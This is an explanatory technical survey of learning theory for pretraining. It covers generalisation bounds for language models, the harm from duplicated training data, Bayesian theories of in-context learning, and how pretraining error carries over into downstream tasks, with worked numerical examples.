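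| Source of the possible gap | Nats per token | As models and data grow together |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, *C* times the loss of random guessing (about 11 nats) | 1.2 | constant |
| Mixing in uniform guesses to keep the loss bounded, √(2*C*) | 0.5 | constant |
| Rounding the parameters to 3 bits | 0.1 | shrinks |
| Variation of the loss from token to token | 0.03 | shrinks |

The total is about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guarantee is very loose, but it is still far better than the 11 nats of random guessing. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and confirmed that the last two terms fall as the models grow.

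The two largest terms stay constant only because the calculation gives every parameter the same number of bits. A second method instead estimates how much information the model has absorbed. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the corpus token by token, using the model's predictions to shorten the message, and both train their models on each token as it arrives. The encoded length of each token is the model's loss when it first sees that token, so the length of the whole message is the area under the training curve. The finished model could have encoded the same corpus in a shorter message. The difference in length is an estimated upper limit on the information the model absorbed.

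Training curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, so this difference grows more slowly than the corpus. For the Pythia models, it grew roughly as the square root of model size, with data growing in proportion. At that rate, a model trained on a hundred times as much data would absorb only ten times as much information, and *C* would fall to a tenth. At Pythia's sizes, this method gives looser bounds than counting bits, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to give tighter ones above around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They do not explain why training curves have this shape. Their guarantee, like the token-level bounds by Lotfi and colleagues, does not cover new contexts.

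### Tokens that depend on each other

The fresh-sample argument requires a batch to be independent of the parameters, but the tokens within the batch can depend on each other. A batch of newly drawn documents therefore still gives an unbiased estimate, though the dependence between tokens makes it noisier than the token count suggests.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) quantifies this effect for sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Its bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly how long a sequence takes to forget where it started. If the mixing time is four times as long, the same guarantee needs four times as many tokens. In the paper's experiments on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, giving the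 model a longer context lowered training loss more than test loss, so the gap widened.

Longer documents and more documents also help with different things. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) analyses a model of text in which the next word depends partly on rules common to all documents and partly on a context specific to each one. A learner can pool all the documents to find the common rules, but it has to infer each document's context from that document alone.

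Bias returns when related text is spread over several batches. If a model trains on the first half of an article and then on the second half a few steps later, the second half is no longer independent of the parameters. Randomly shuffling whole documents largely removes this problem, but it does not help when the corpus contains the same document twice.

### Duplicates in a single pass

A single pass over a corpus with duplicates is partly a multi-epoch run. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in each batch come from pages the model has already memorised, with a loss near zero, and its loss on everything else is 3 nats. The training curve then shows about 2.7 nats, which is about 0.3 nats below the loss on new text. A copyright notice that appears on a million websites will also appear on new ones, so including its low loss gives a fair estimate for the web as it is, but a misleading one for text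 without such repetition.

Duplicates also make the model itself worse. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of documents that appeared many times. They kept total compute fixed and varied only the size of the pool and the number of repeats. The loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, depending on the run.

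These small percentages correspond to a lot of wasted compute because language-model loss falls so slowly as compute increases. For the 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. The model performed only as well as one trained on unrepeated data with 67% of the compute, so repeating a tenth of the tokens wasted about a third of the compute. For the smallest model, the waste was 19%. The conversion from loss to compute depends on a curve fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident in the peak at intermediate repeats than in the exact percentages.

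They reproduced the peak in a linear regression where the model sees only some of the relevant variables. The unseen variables act as noise, which averages out over independent examples but not over copies of the same example, since every copy carries the same noise. Examples repeated only a few times have little weight. If the pool of repeated examples is very small, the model can memorise them with little effect on what else it learns. The damage is greatest when the pool is too large to memorise easily and is repeated often enough for its noise to distort what the model learns.

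The number of repeats at which a model performed worst was almost inversely proportional to its size. Extended to 7 billion parameters, the fitted formula would put the worst case at about eight repeats. But a model that size would be twenty times as large as the largest in the study, and at around 70 billion parameters the formula gives less than one repeat, which is meaningless.

### What counts as a duplicate

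Developers usually remove duplicates by comparing whole documents, which misses passages that otherwise different pages share. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists web templates, navigation bars, quotations and pieces of code among the repeated text that remains. *Merlin* (2026) reports that Lee and others found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, and that later work found near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

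Whether two texts are duplicates may also depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German. They then compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those for unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the changes were clearly more similar, so a translation taught the model less that was new.

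Kazdan and colleagues summarise the effect in a formula for the effective number of documents, *m* / (1 + *a*(*m* − 1)/*S*). Here *m* is the actual number of documents, *S* is the number of distinct meanings in the source, and *a* runs from 0, when documents with the same meaning have unrelated effects on the model, to 1, when they have the same effect. If *m* is 200 million and *S* is 100 million, the corpus is equivalent to about 167 million independent documents for a weak model with *a* = 0.1, but only 100 million for a stronger model with *a* = 0.5.

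Large corpora also contain more near-duplicates than small samples from them suggest. Kazdan and colleagues took a deduplicated collection of about 190 million web pages and measured each document's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The similarity rose steadily as the sample grew, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

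Training models large enough to treat translations as duplicates was not feasible, so the experiments tested the effect of duplicates with exact repeats, drawing documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Even with a small pool, the smallest models did about as well as with practically unlimited data, but the penalty for repetition grew quickly with model size. A developer who tests a corpus on small models could therefore wrongly conclude that it is effectively infinite. The harm from paraphrases and translations is still an inference, and the results with exact repeats probably overstate it.

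Developers repeat some text deliberately. GPT-3 was trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, and Olmo 3's data includes extra copies of highly rated pages. After the first copy, the loss on such text is no longer an unbiased estimate, even if the whole run covers less than one epoch. This few repeats probably does the model only modest harm, since Chudnovsky and colleagues generally found less damage from repeating a large pool a few times than from intermediate settings. However, their repeated documents were no better than the rest, so their experiments measure the harm from repetition but not the benefit developers hope to get from showing a model its best text more often.

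## Theories that assume pretraining has succeeded perfectly

A model trained without repeated data can still fall well short of the best possible model. Many theorists set this shortfall aside by assuming that the model's probabilities exactly match those of the pretraining distribution, so that the KL divergence between them is zero. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, for example, Lin and Lee (2024) assume optimal training on "infinitely large pretraining data". *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a similar assumption as common in research on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

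If a model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, a theorist can ignore sampling error, model size and the training algorithm. The model answers a prompt with whatever continuation is likely under that distribution, which the theorist can study without training anything. The remaining question is whether the distribution and the objective used to learn it provide what the task needs.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

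Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although it was trained only to continue ordinary documents. To explain this, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assumed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that every document has a hidden concept which governs how its text proceeds. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. Formally, each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token in each one. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, because the next token depends on the concept.

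A prompt consists of *n* independent examples of the same concept, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. A model with an exact fit answers with the probabilities

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. If p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the right concept as examples accumulate, the model ends up answering as if someone had told it the task.

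Prompts do not look like documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and a wrong concept might give such jumps a higher probability than the right one does. Xie and colleagues therefore require each example to provide more evidence for the right concept than the joins between examples can provide against it. Suppose each token provides on average 0.2 nats of evidence against a rival concept, and the joins can provide up to 1 nat per example in the rival's favour. Examples of three tokens provide only 0.6 nats, which is too little to guarantee that the prompt favours the right concept. Examples of ten tokens provide 2 nats, so the rival loses at least 1 nat per example on average, and five examples cut its odds by a factor of about 150.

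The main theorem is that if this condition holds for every rival, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. When some rivals are too similar to rule out, they also give similar answers, and the bound on the excess risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. Both results require the right concept to be in the pretraining distribution.

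To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples in the prompt (up to 64) and their length (3 to 10 tokens), as the theory predicts. When all the documents came from a single concept, additional examples did not help. In-context learning also failed after training on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. It failed again on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data. Even a model that fit the training mixture exactly would fail on those prompts, because it would give no probability to concepts outside the mixture.

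The experiment shows that networks trained on a finite sample can come close enough to perfect pretraining for the theory's predictions to hold. It doesn't test whether web text resembles a mixture of hidden Markov models, because the training documents were generated from such a mixture.

### What perfect pretraining does not guarantee

In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) asks whether a model with infinite data, compute and size could do everything. The proofs need only a model that solves its pretraining task perfectly, so they would also apply to one that had perfectly learned a collection of 100,000 sentences.

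The argument uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relationships to each other. Here the pretraining objective defines the relationships, such as how similar two images are or which texts can follow a given text. A prompt is also an input, so prompting a frozen model can only reveal how the prompt relates to the new input. Yuan proves that prompting solves a task if and only if some prompt's relationship to each input is the answer the task requires for that input.

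One example is a method that rotates photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a model to predict the angle. The objective guarantees only that the model learns about rotation. If the prompt is a photograph of a heron, the model is guaranteed to recognise only whether a second photograph is the same picture rotated, and by how much. It is not guaranteed to distinguish a different heron from a scan of a tumour, since neither is a rotation of the first picture. Prompting is therefore not guaranteed to work for classifying images or outlining objects, however many photographs the model has seen. Yuan acknowledges that a real network may well learn more than the objective guarantees.

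Fine-tuning, by which Yuan means training another network on top of the frozen model, is more powerful than prompting. With enough labelled data and compute, it can solve any task that can be defined using the relationships from pretraining. In the rotation example, it can learn to give every image the same answer, which prompting cannot do. Yuan treats this as a rough upper bound, because in practice the added network is small. Fine-tuning of this kind also cannot recover information that pretraining discarded, because the added network receives only the representation and cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same one.

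The theorem is less useful for language models because there it requires a prompt after which the model's continuations match the correct answers for every input. This requirement is close to a definition of a prompt that works.

### Hidden factors that the inputs do not reveal

A better objective would fix the rotation example, but sometimes the inputs lack the necessary information. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) considers an input *x* whose label depends on it only through a hidden factor *z*. Pretraining is meant to learn how *z* relates to *x*. In the paper's counterexample, the entries of *x* are independent standard normal variables, and *z* = *Ax* for some unknown matrix *A*.

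With two measurements, *z* might be the first (*A* = [1 0]) or the second (*A* = [0 1]). The unlabelled data forms the same round cloud of points in both cases, so you can't tell them apart even with a billion inputs or the exact formula for their distribution. Statisticians say that *A* is not identifiable from the inputs. A model of the inputs can therefore have a KL divergence of zero and contain no information about *A*. Pretraining then doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if there are 1,000 measurements and the label is *z* without noise, solving for *A* takes 1,000 labelled examples with or without pretraining.

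Paired data can help even though more data of the same kind can't. Suppose every input comes with a second view that has the same *z* but is otherwise redrawn. If *z* is the first measurement, the two views always agree on the first and usually differ on the second, so unlabelled pairs reveal *A*. The framework of Ge and colleagues allows for side information like this, which is how it covers contrastive learning.

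The two bird species with overlapping curves were a milder case, since unlabelled data could reveal both curves but not which species each belonged to. With ten species there are 3.6 million ways to match names to clusters, but a few labels are enough to identify the correct one. If the clusters are well separated and equally common, it takes on average about 29 randomly chosen birds to get at least one from each.

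Ge and colleagues use an "informative condition" to distinguish the harmless cases from the fatal ones. It requires that an error in the learned distribution of the inputs (and any side information) cause an error at most κ times as large in the learned relationship between *x* and *z*, after any renaming that the downstream task can correct for. Mixtures of clusters can satisfy this condition, but no finite κ works for *z* = *Ax*. They later use the same condition to bound the error from a finite sample.

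### Exact and nearly exact fits

Conclusions that follow from a perfect fit may not hold for a model whose fit is only very close to perfect. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of models that includes next-token predictors. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their features vary enough to span every dimension, each representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. For example, one model might have features *u* and *v* where the other has *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, and a linear predictor would do equally well with either pair. But Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them and still have representations that are far from being linear transformations of each other.

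Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply a similar objection to the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Because long prompts are so rare in pretraining text, they can construct, for any tolerance, however small, a distribution that is within that KL divergence of the mixture but gives the wrong answer to a sufficiently long prompt. Suppose that the Marie Curie prompt occurs in one document in a billion, and that a model swaps the correct probabilities of 0.7 for "Polish" and 0.3 for "German". The KL divergence is 0.34 nats on that prompt but only 0.34 billionths of a nat averaged over all documents, which no measurement of loss would detect.

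The construction proves only that such a model exists, and ordinary training may never produce one. Reizinger and colleagues accept that real language models learn in context. They attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss.

Even an exact fit to the pretraining distribution doesn't determine how a model behaves on prompts that have zero probability in it. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. No such string begins with "abaa", so the loss doesn't constrain what the model produces after that prompt. The transformer still completed 43.7% of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, given additional training to make them better or worse at this, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates.

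Xie and colleagues had already noticed that loss does not fully determine in-context accuracy. In their synthetic test, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, but the 16-layer model was more accurate. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined this more directly by generating text from a known random grammar, so they had unlimited fresh data and knew the lowest possible loss exactly. They then used a linear predictor on frozen features to identify grammatical categories.

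| Experiment | Model | Pretraining loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 50-token vocabulary | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% (± 7.1) |
| | Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% (± 3.4) |
| | LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% (± 1.1) |
| Liu and colleagues, one grammar task | Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% |
| | Transformer, trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% |
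| | Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% |

The difference between Xie and colleagues' two transformers is weak evidence, because the 95% intervals overlap and the larger model was no better with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. Their LSTM is more convincing evidence. It was much more accurate than either transformer, despite having a slightly higher loss and only 28 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the larger transformer.

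The last row of the table is the hardest to explain with theories that assume an exact fit. Its representation is the true probabilities of the hidden token, so its pretraining loss is the lowest possible, yet it gave the worst result on the downstream task. The normally trained transformer must have features that suit a linear predictor better than these probabilities do. Liu and colleagues suggest that after the loss has levelled off, noise in gradient descent keeps moving the parameters towards flatter regions, where small changes to them affect the loss less, and that models in these regions transfer better.

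A recent result on real text points the same way, although its models are far from a perfect fit. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of the open one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 trained with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. The version with the lowest pretraining loss (2.609) did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than two versions with stronger weight decay and losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

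### Separating two kinds of error

Assuming an exact fit is useful because it separates the error that pretraining could reduce from the error it could not. For squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) show in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that a model's expected error is exactly the sum of the Bayes gap (the distance between the model and the ideal predictor) and the posterior variance (the ideal predictor's own error).

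Suppose each task is to estimate a hidden number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each example in the prompt shows the number plus noise of variance 1. After four examples, the ideal predictor adds them up and divides by five, which pulls the estimate towards zero because hidden numbers near zero are more common. Its expected squared error is 0.20. A model that takes the plain average has an error of 0.25, so its Bayes gap is 0.05. More pretraining could remove that gap, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the remaining 0.20.

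This identity assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the pretraining data. It therefore doesn't address Reizinger and colleagues' objection, which concerns prompts so rare that they hardly affect pretraining loss.

Idealised theories can also gain some support by correctly predicting how imperfect models behave. Lin and Lee analysed an ideal predictor trained on several groups of related tasks. It mainly uses the first few examples in a prompt to infer which group the task belongs to, and also learns the particular task as more are added. Examples with misleading labels should therefore help at first, as long as they still point to a familiar task, but do harm once there are enough for the model to learn the wrong labels. Earlier experiments had used too few examples to show this reversal. With more examples, Lin and Lee observed it in several language models, including Llama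 2 and GPT-4, none of which fits its pretraining distribution exactly.

But knowing that a distribution contains some information does not tell us how much text we would need to extract it. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if writers are truthful, the exact probabilities of sentences determine whether one sentence entails another. Counting sentences in a real corpus gives good enough estimates of these probabilities only for very short sentences. For slightly longer ones, a model would have to extrapolate the probabilities from the text it has.

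## How pretraining error carries over into downstream tasks

Pretraining on a finite corpus leaves a model with slightly different features from those it would learn from the whole input distribution. Fitting a predictor on these features with *n* labelled examples adds a further error, because *n* is also finite. How many unlabelled samples are needed to make the pretraining error negligible?

### A bound with one term for each stage

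Ge and colleagues give an answer that covers many kinds of pretraining. Their learner has a set of candidate models of the inputs and picks the one that gives the *m* unlabelled samples the highest probability. It then freezes that model and picks, from a set of candidate predictors, the one with the lowest loss on the *n* labelled examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

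√(C_pre/*m*) + √(C_task/*n*).

For a learner that fits both the model of the inputs and the predictor using only the labelled examples, the usual bound is √(C_joint/*n*).

Each *C* measures how much choice the learner has. C_task is the logarithm of the size of the smallest cover of the candidate predictors, a shortlist like the one Benedek and Itai used. C_joint is the same quantity for pairs of a model and a predictor. C_pre uses a stricter shortlist, in which each candidate model's probability density must lie entirely under some entry, with a total gap between the two of at most 1/*m*. When the candidates have a fixed number of parameters, all three are roughly parameter counts.

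The pretraining term comes about in three steps:

1. With *N* entries on the shortlist for pretraining, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted and true distributions of the inputs differ by at most 3√(ln(*N*/δ)/*m*) in the probability of any event.
2. By the informative condition, the error in the learned relationship between the input *x* and *z*, the hidden factor behind the label, is at most κ times as large.
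3. If no prediction can lose more than *L*, even the best predictor for these features may have an excess risk of up to 12κ*L*√(ln(*N*/δ)/*m*).

Even where the informative condition holds, κ can be large. Ge and colleagues show this for factor models, in which a few hidden factors drive many measurements, as a handful of economic factors might drive thousands of share prices. In these models κ is at most of order (*s*_max + 1)⁴/*s*_min³, where *s*_max and *s*_min are the strengths of the strongest and weakest factors. Halving *s*_min multiplies this bound by eight. Since the pretraining term falls only as 1/√*m*, offsetting that increase takes 64 times as much unlabelled data.

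For contrastive learning, Ge and colleagues use a weaker condition. It requires only that some predictor on top of the learned model give nearly the right joint distribution of inputs and labels.

### When the bound favours pretraining

Suppose that inputs with 1,000 measurements form ten equally common clusters, and that the label depends on the cluster. It takes 10,000 numbers to describe the ten centres, so C_pre and C_joint are about 10,000. The predictor only has to give each cluster a label, so C_task is about 10. With 100,000 labelled examples, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

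| Unlabelled samples | Pretraining term | Label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 10 million | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| None (labels alone) | – | 0.316 | 0.316 |

Pretraining would be better under the formula once *m* was about 7% larger than *n*, but the theorem for this case applies only when *m* is at least on the order of a million. The two terms are equal when *m*/*n* = C_pre/C_task, which here requires 100 million unlabelled samples.

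Pretraining has such a large advantage here because the task is very simple once the clusters are known. If C_pre and C_task were both 5,000 and C_joint were 10,000, pretraining would need almost six unlabelled samples per label to break even, and infinite unlabelled data would lower the bound by only 29%.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a learner may do much better than its bound. The theorem for clusters requires their centres to be at least 100√(*d* ln *K*) apart, where *d* is the number of measurements and *K* the number of clusters. In this example that is about 4,800 times the standard deviation of a single measurement, while two points in the same cluster are typically only about 45 standard deviations apart. A learner with only the labelled examples could therefore sort them into clusters by distance, and would then need about as few labels as the pretrained learner.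 The figure of 0.316 is what a general-purpose bound guarantees for labels alone, so it is a poor guide to how well a learner can do with them.

### The exact error in large samples

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, calculated the error itself for a learner that fits a linear predictor to pretrained features by least squares. Write *a* for the ratio *m*/*n*. As both samples grow and *a* stays fixed, the excess risk times *n* approaches

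σ²*k* + *W*/*a*.

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and *k* is the number of features (assuming none is redundant). *W* is a random quantity whose distribution depends on the pretraining loss, the data and the task, but not on the sample sizes. Dividing by *n* gives an excess risk of about σ²*k*/*n* + *W*/*m*.

The floor, σ²*k*, is the value least squares would reach with perfect features. Noise in the labels adds about σ²/*n* of error for each of the *k* weights, and unlabelled data cannot reduce it. The pretraining term arises because the features are slightly wrong. By a version of the central limit theorem, they miss their ideal values by about 1/√*m*, so their squared error is about 1/*m*. Least squares can also wrongly attribute to the features some of what they fail to capture, but that error shrinks faster than 1/*n*.

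Pretraining often does not determine the features uniquely, which makes "ideal values" hard to define. If the loss depends only on how similar the features of two inputs are, rotating all the features together leaves it unchanged, so two equally good runs can end with very different parameters. Tinati and Tu therefore track only quantities that these rotations do not change. They show that least squares makes the same predictions whichever rotation pretraining finds.

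A learner without pretraining has to fit the features and the final weights from labels alone. If this amounts to d_base parameters, its excess risk times *n* tends to σ²d_base. Pretraining then has the lower average error whenever *a* exceeds the threshold

*a*₀ = E[*W*] / (σ²(d_base − *k*)),

where E[*W*] is the average of *W*. The denominator is the cost of the parameters that pretraining spares the labelled data from having to determine. Noisier labels raise that cost and so lower the threshold.

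Comparing averages in this way requires that rare, disastrous samples do not dominate them, which Tinati and Tu assume but do not prove. They checked the limiting formula in simulations with four clusters in 20 dimensions and two unlabelled samples per label. As *n* grew, the error distribution moved towards the predicted one.

### An example with 1,000 inputs

Tinati and Tu apply their formula to a simplified form of contrastive learning. Each input has *d* independent coordinates, and each unlabelled sample consists of two views of one item and a view of an unrelated item. Matching views agree exactly on the first coordinate, have a correlation of 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The best *k* features are therefore the first *k* coordinates, which are also the only ones that affect the label. In this case

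*W* = 2*S* × χ²(*d* − *k*), where *S* = Σ *i*(1 + 1/*i*² + τ) and τ = Σ 1/*i*²,

and both sums run from *i* = 1 to *k*. The chi-squared variable χ²(*d* − *k*) has an average of *d* − *k*. It reflects the features' random tilt towards the *d* − *k* coordinates that they ought to ignore.

Tinati and Tu leave this as a formula, but it is easy to put numbers in. With 1,000 coordinates, ten features and noise of variance 1, the floor is 10 and *S* is about 143.2. *W* then averages 2 × 143.2 × 990, or about 283,500, and varies by about 4.5% from one corpus to another. A learner with only labels has to fit all 1,000 weights, so its excess risk times *n* is 1,000. With 10,000 labels, the formulas give:

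| Unlabelled samples per label (*a*) | Unlabelled samples | Pretraining term | Floor + pretraining term | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 2,835 | 2,845 | 0.284 |
| 286 | 2.9 million | 991 | 1,001 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 283 | 293 | 0.029 |
| 28,350 | 283.5 million | 10 | 20 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.001 |
| Labels alone | None | – | 1,000 | 0.100 |

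Pretraining becomes worthwhile at about 286 unlabelled samples per label, but the finite corpus remains the larger source of error until there are about 28,000 per label. Between those points, assuming infinite unlabelled data badly underestimates the error. At 1,000 unlabelled samples per label, for instance, that assumption gives an excess risk of 0.001 instead of the actual 0.029.

The threshold does not depend on the number of coordinates, because *d* − *k* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Each additional irrelevant coordinate makes pretraining and learning from labels harder to the same degree. Doubling the number of features to 20, however, raises the threshold to about 1,100. Later features raise it the most because their values barely agree across matching views. With ten features, the tenth contributes 25.6 to *S* and the first only 3.5.

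If the corpus is fixed at 10 million unlabelled samples, pretraining contributes 0.028 to the excess risk however many labels are added. Beyond about 35,000 labels, it would be better to discard the pretrained features and fit all 1,000 weights from scratch.

The formula holds only for large samples. In this example, a learner that predicts zero for every input has an excess risk of 2.93, and features that miss part of the signal cannot add more excess risk than that. But 283,500/*m* exceeds 2.93 when *m* is below about 97,000.

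### Earlier bounds and what they assume

Before these results, theorists had derived finite-sample bounds from more specific assumptions about how the inputs relate to the labels. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) treats contrastive learning as a graph problem. The graph's points are all the altered views of all possible images, and a line joins two views if the same image could produce both. Two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them. A husky and a Birman cat almost never share a view.

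HaoChen and colleagues assume that the graph has a limited number of clusters, each well connected internally, and that a single view nearly always reveals the label. With infinite pretraining data, the downstream error is then about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms, where α is the error rate when guessing the label from one view and ρ measures how well connected the clusters are. If α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the error is about 1%. Finite samples add two terms, which shrink as 1/√*m* and 1/√*n*. The amount of unlabelled data their bound requires grows with the sixth power of the number of clusters, so doubling the number of clusters could require 64 times as much data. The number of labels it requires does not depend on the network's complexity.

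The graph for a real corpus would have almost no edges, because two images hardly ever share a view. A method that relied on this graph would need a number of images that grows exponentially with their dimension. The theory avoids this requirement by assuming a network of limited flexibility that can still represent the ideal features. Such a network cannot give every image unrelated features, so what it learns from the corpus also applies to images that fall between those in the corpus.

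Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, split each input into two parts and train a model to predict one from the other. In their example, the pretraining task is to predict an image's colours from the rest of the image, and the downstream task is to classify landscapes as desert, forest or sea. They assume that the two parts are independent given the label, so once you know the picture shows a desert, seeing its shapes doesn't help you predict its colours any better.

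Suppose that the shapes in an image make it 70% likely to be a desert, 20% a forest and 10% a sea. The best prediction of its colours is 0.7 times the average desert colours plus 0.2 times the average forest colours plus 0.1 times the average sea colours. If none of these averages is a blend of the other two, a linear predictor can recover the three probabilities from this prediction. A model that has learned only to predict colours has therefore also learned to recognise landscapes.

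Lee and colleagues begin by assuming perfect pretraining because unlabelled data "is cheap to obtain". They then drop this assumption, along with exact independence, and get an excess risk of order

σ²*d*₂/*n* + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β².

Here *d*₂ is the number of features, ε_CI measures the dependence that remains between the two parts once the label (and possibly some further hidden variables) is known, and ε_pre is the pretraining error. The constant β is larger when the predicted part depends more strongly on the label. If β is 0.1, the squared pretraining error is multiplied by 100. The bound takes ε_pre as given, so it does not give the number of unlabelled samples needed. Lee and colleagues point out that more labels cannot reduce ε_CI or ε_pre while the features stay frozen.

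In *The SSL Interplay*, Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023) work with kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed and possibly infinite set of features and can approximate some very wide neural networks. They assume that the correct answer is a combination of features that pretraining would learn from infinite data. The downstream error then includes a term of order *k*/*n* plus a multiple of the excess pretraining loss, which falls as 1/√*m* in general and as 1/*m* when the underlying feature space is finite-dimensional. In a simulation that varied both sample sizes, adding labels soon stopped helping when there were few pretraining samples, as Tinati and Tu's formula would predict.

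| Work | Central assumption | Error from pretraining | Error from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | Shared views connect images of the same kind | 1/√*m* | 1/√*n* |
| Lee and colleagues | The label explains most of the dependence between two parts of the input | taken as given | 1/*n* |
| Cabannes and colleagues | The learned features can express the task | 1/√*m*, or 1/*m* in finite dimension | 1/*n* |
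| Ge and colleagues | An accurate model of the inputs reveals the hidden factors | 1/√*m*, or 1/*m* for factor models | 1/√*n*, or 1/*n* for factor models |
| Tinati and Tu | The ideal features express the task exactly | 1/*m* | 1/*n* |

Cutting the error from pretraining to a tenth takes 100 times as much unlabelled data if the error falls as 1/√*m*, but only ten times as much if it falls as 1/*m*.

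Bounds with the same rate can still differ greatly in their other factors, and Tinati and Tu improve most on earlier work in these factors. In their contrastive example, the pretraining term grows as *k*²(*d* − *k*), whereas the bound of Cabannes and colleagues grows as *k*³(*d* − *k*). With ten features (*k* = 10), the earlier bound would overstate the unlabelled data required by a factor of roughly ten.

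The difference is much larger for factor models. Let *D* be the largest of 1, the strength of the factors, and the size of their effect on the label. The pretraining term in the bound of Ge and colleagues grows as *D*¹⁶ when *D* is large, while Tinati and Tu find that the true term grows no faster than *D*². Doubling *D* multiplies the term in the bound by about 65,000 and the true term by at most four. A developer who used the bound to decide how much data to collect would collect far too much.

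### Where the assumptions fail

All these results assume independent samples. If a corpus contains every sample twice, *m* is half the number of stored samples, and the threshold in the example above rises from 286 stored samples per label to about 570. The labelled examples must also be independent of the corpus, which they are not if the pretraining text contains the downstream inputs.

Most of the results also assume that pretraining finds the model that best fits its sample. Finzi and colleagues found that language models usually stop well short of this, and the shortfall would add to the errors calculated here. Cabannes and colleagues do prove their faster rates for a version of stochastic gradient descent, but only for kernel methods.

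The exact formula depends heavily on the assumption that the ideal features can express the task. Suppose the label in the example also depends slightly on the eleventh coordinate, with a weight of 0.1. A predictor that uses only the first ten coordinates then has an excess risk of at least 0.01, even with unlimited unlabelled and labelled data. Learning from labels alone would overtake it at around 99,000 labels. Real tasks seldom fit a model's features exactly, so some error of this kind is likely to remain, and more data from the same pretraining distribution will not remove it.

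Keeping more features makes such omissions less likely, but leaves more weights to fit from the labels. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off exactly in a simple case where pretraining finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. Keeping as few directions as possible works best when there is plenty of unlabelled data and few labels. Larger representations do better when there is little unlabelled data, because pretraining may have ranked the useful direction too low. Njaradi and colleagues saw similar patterns in autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs) and in pretrained language models.

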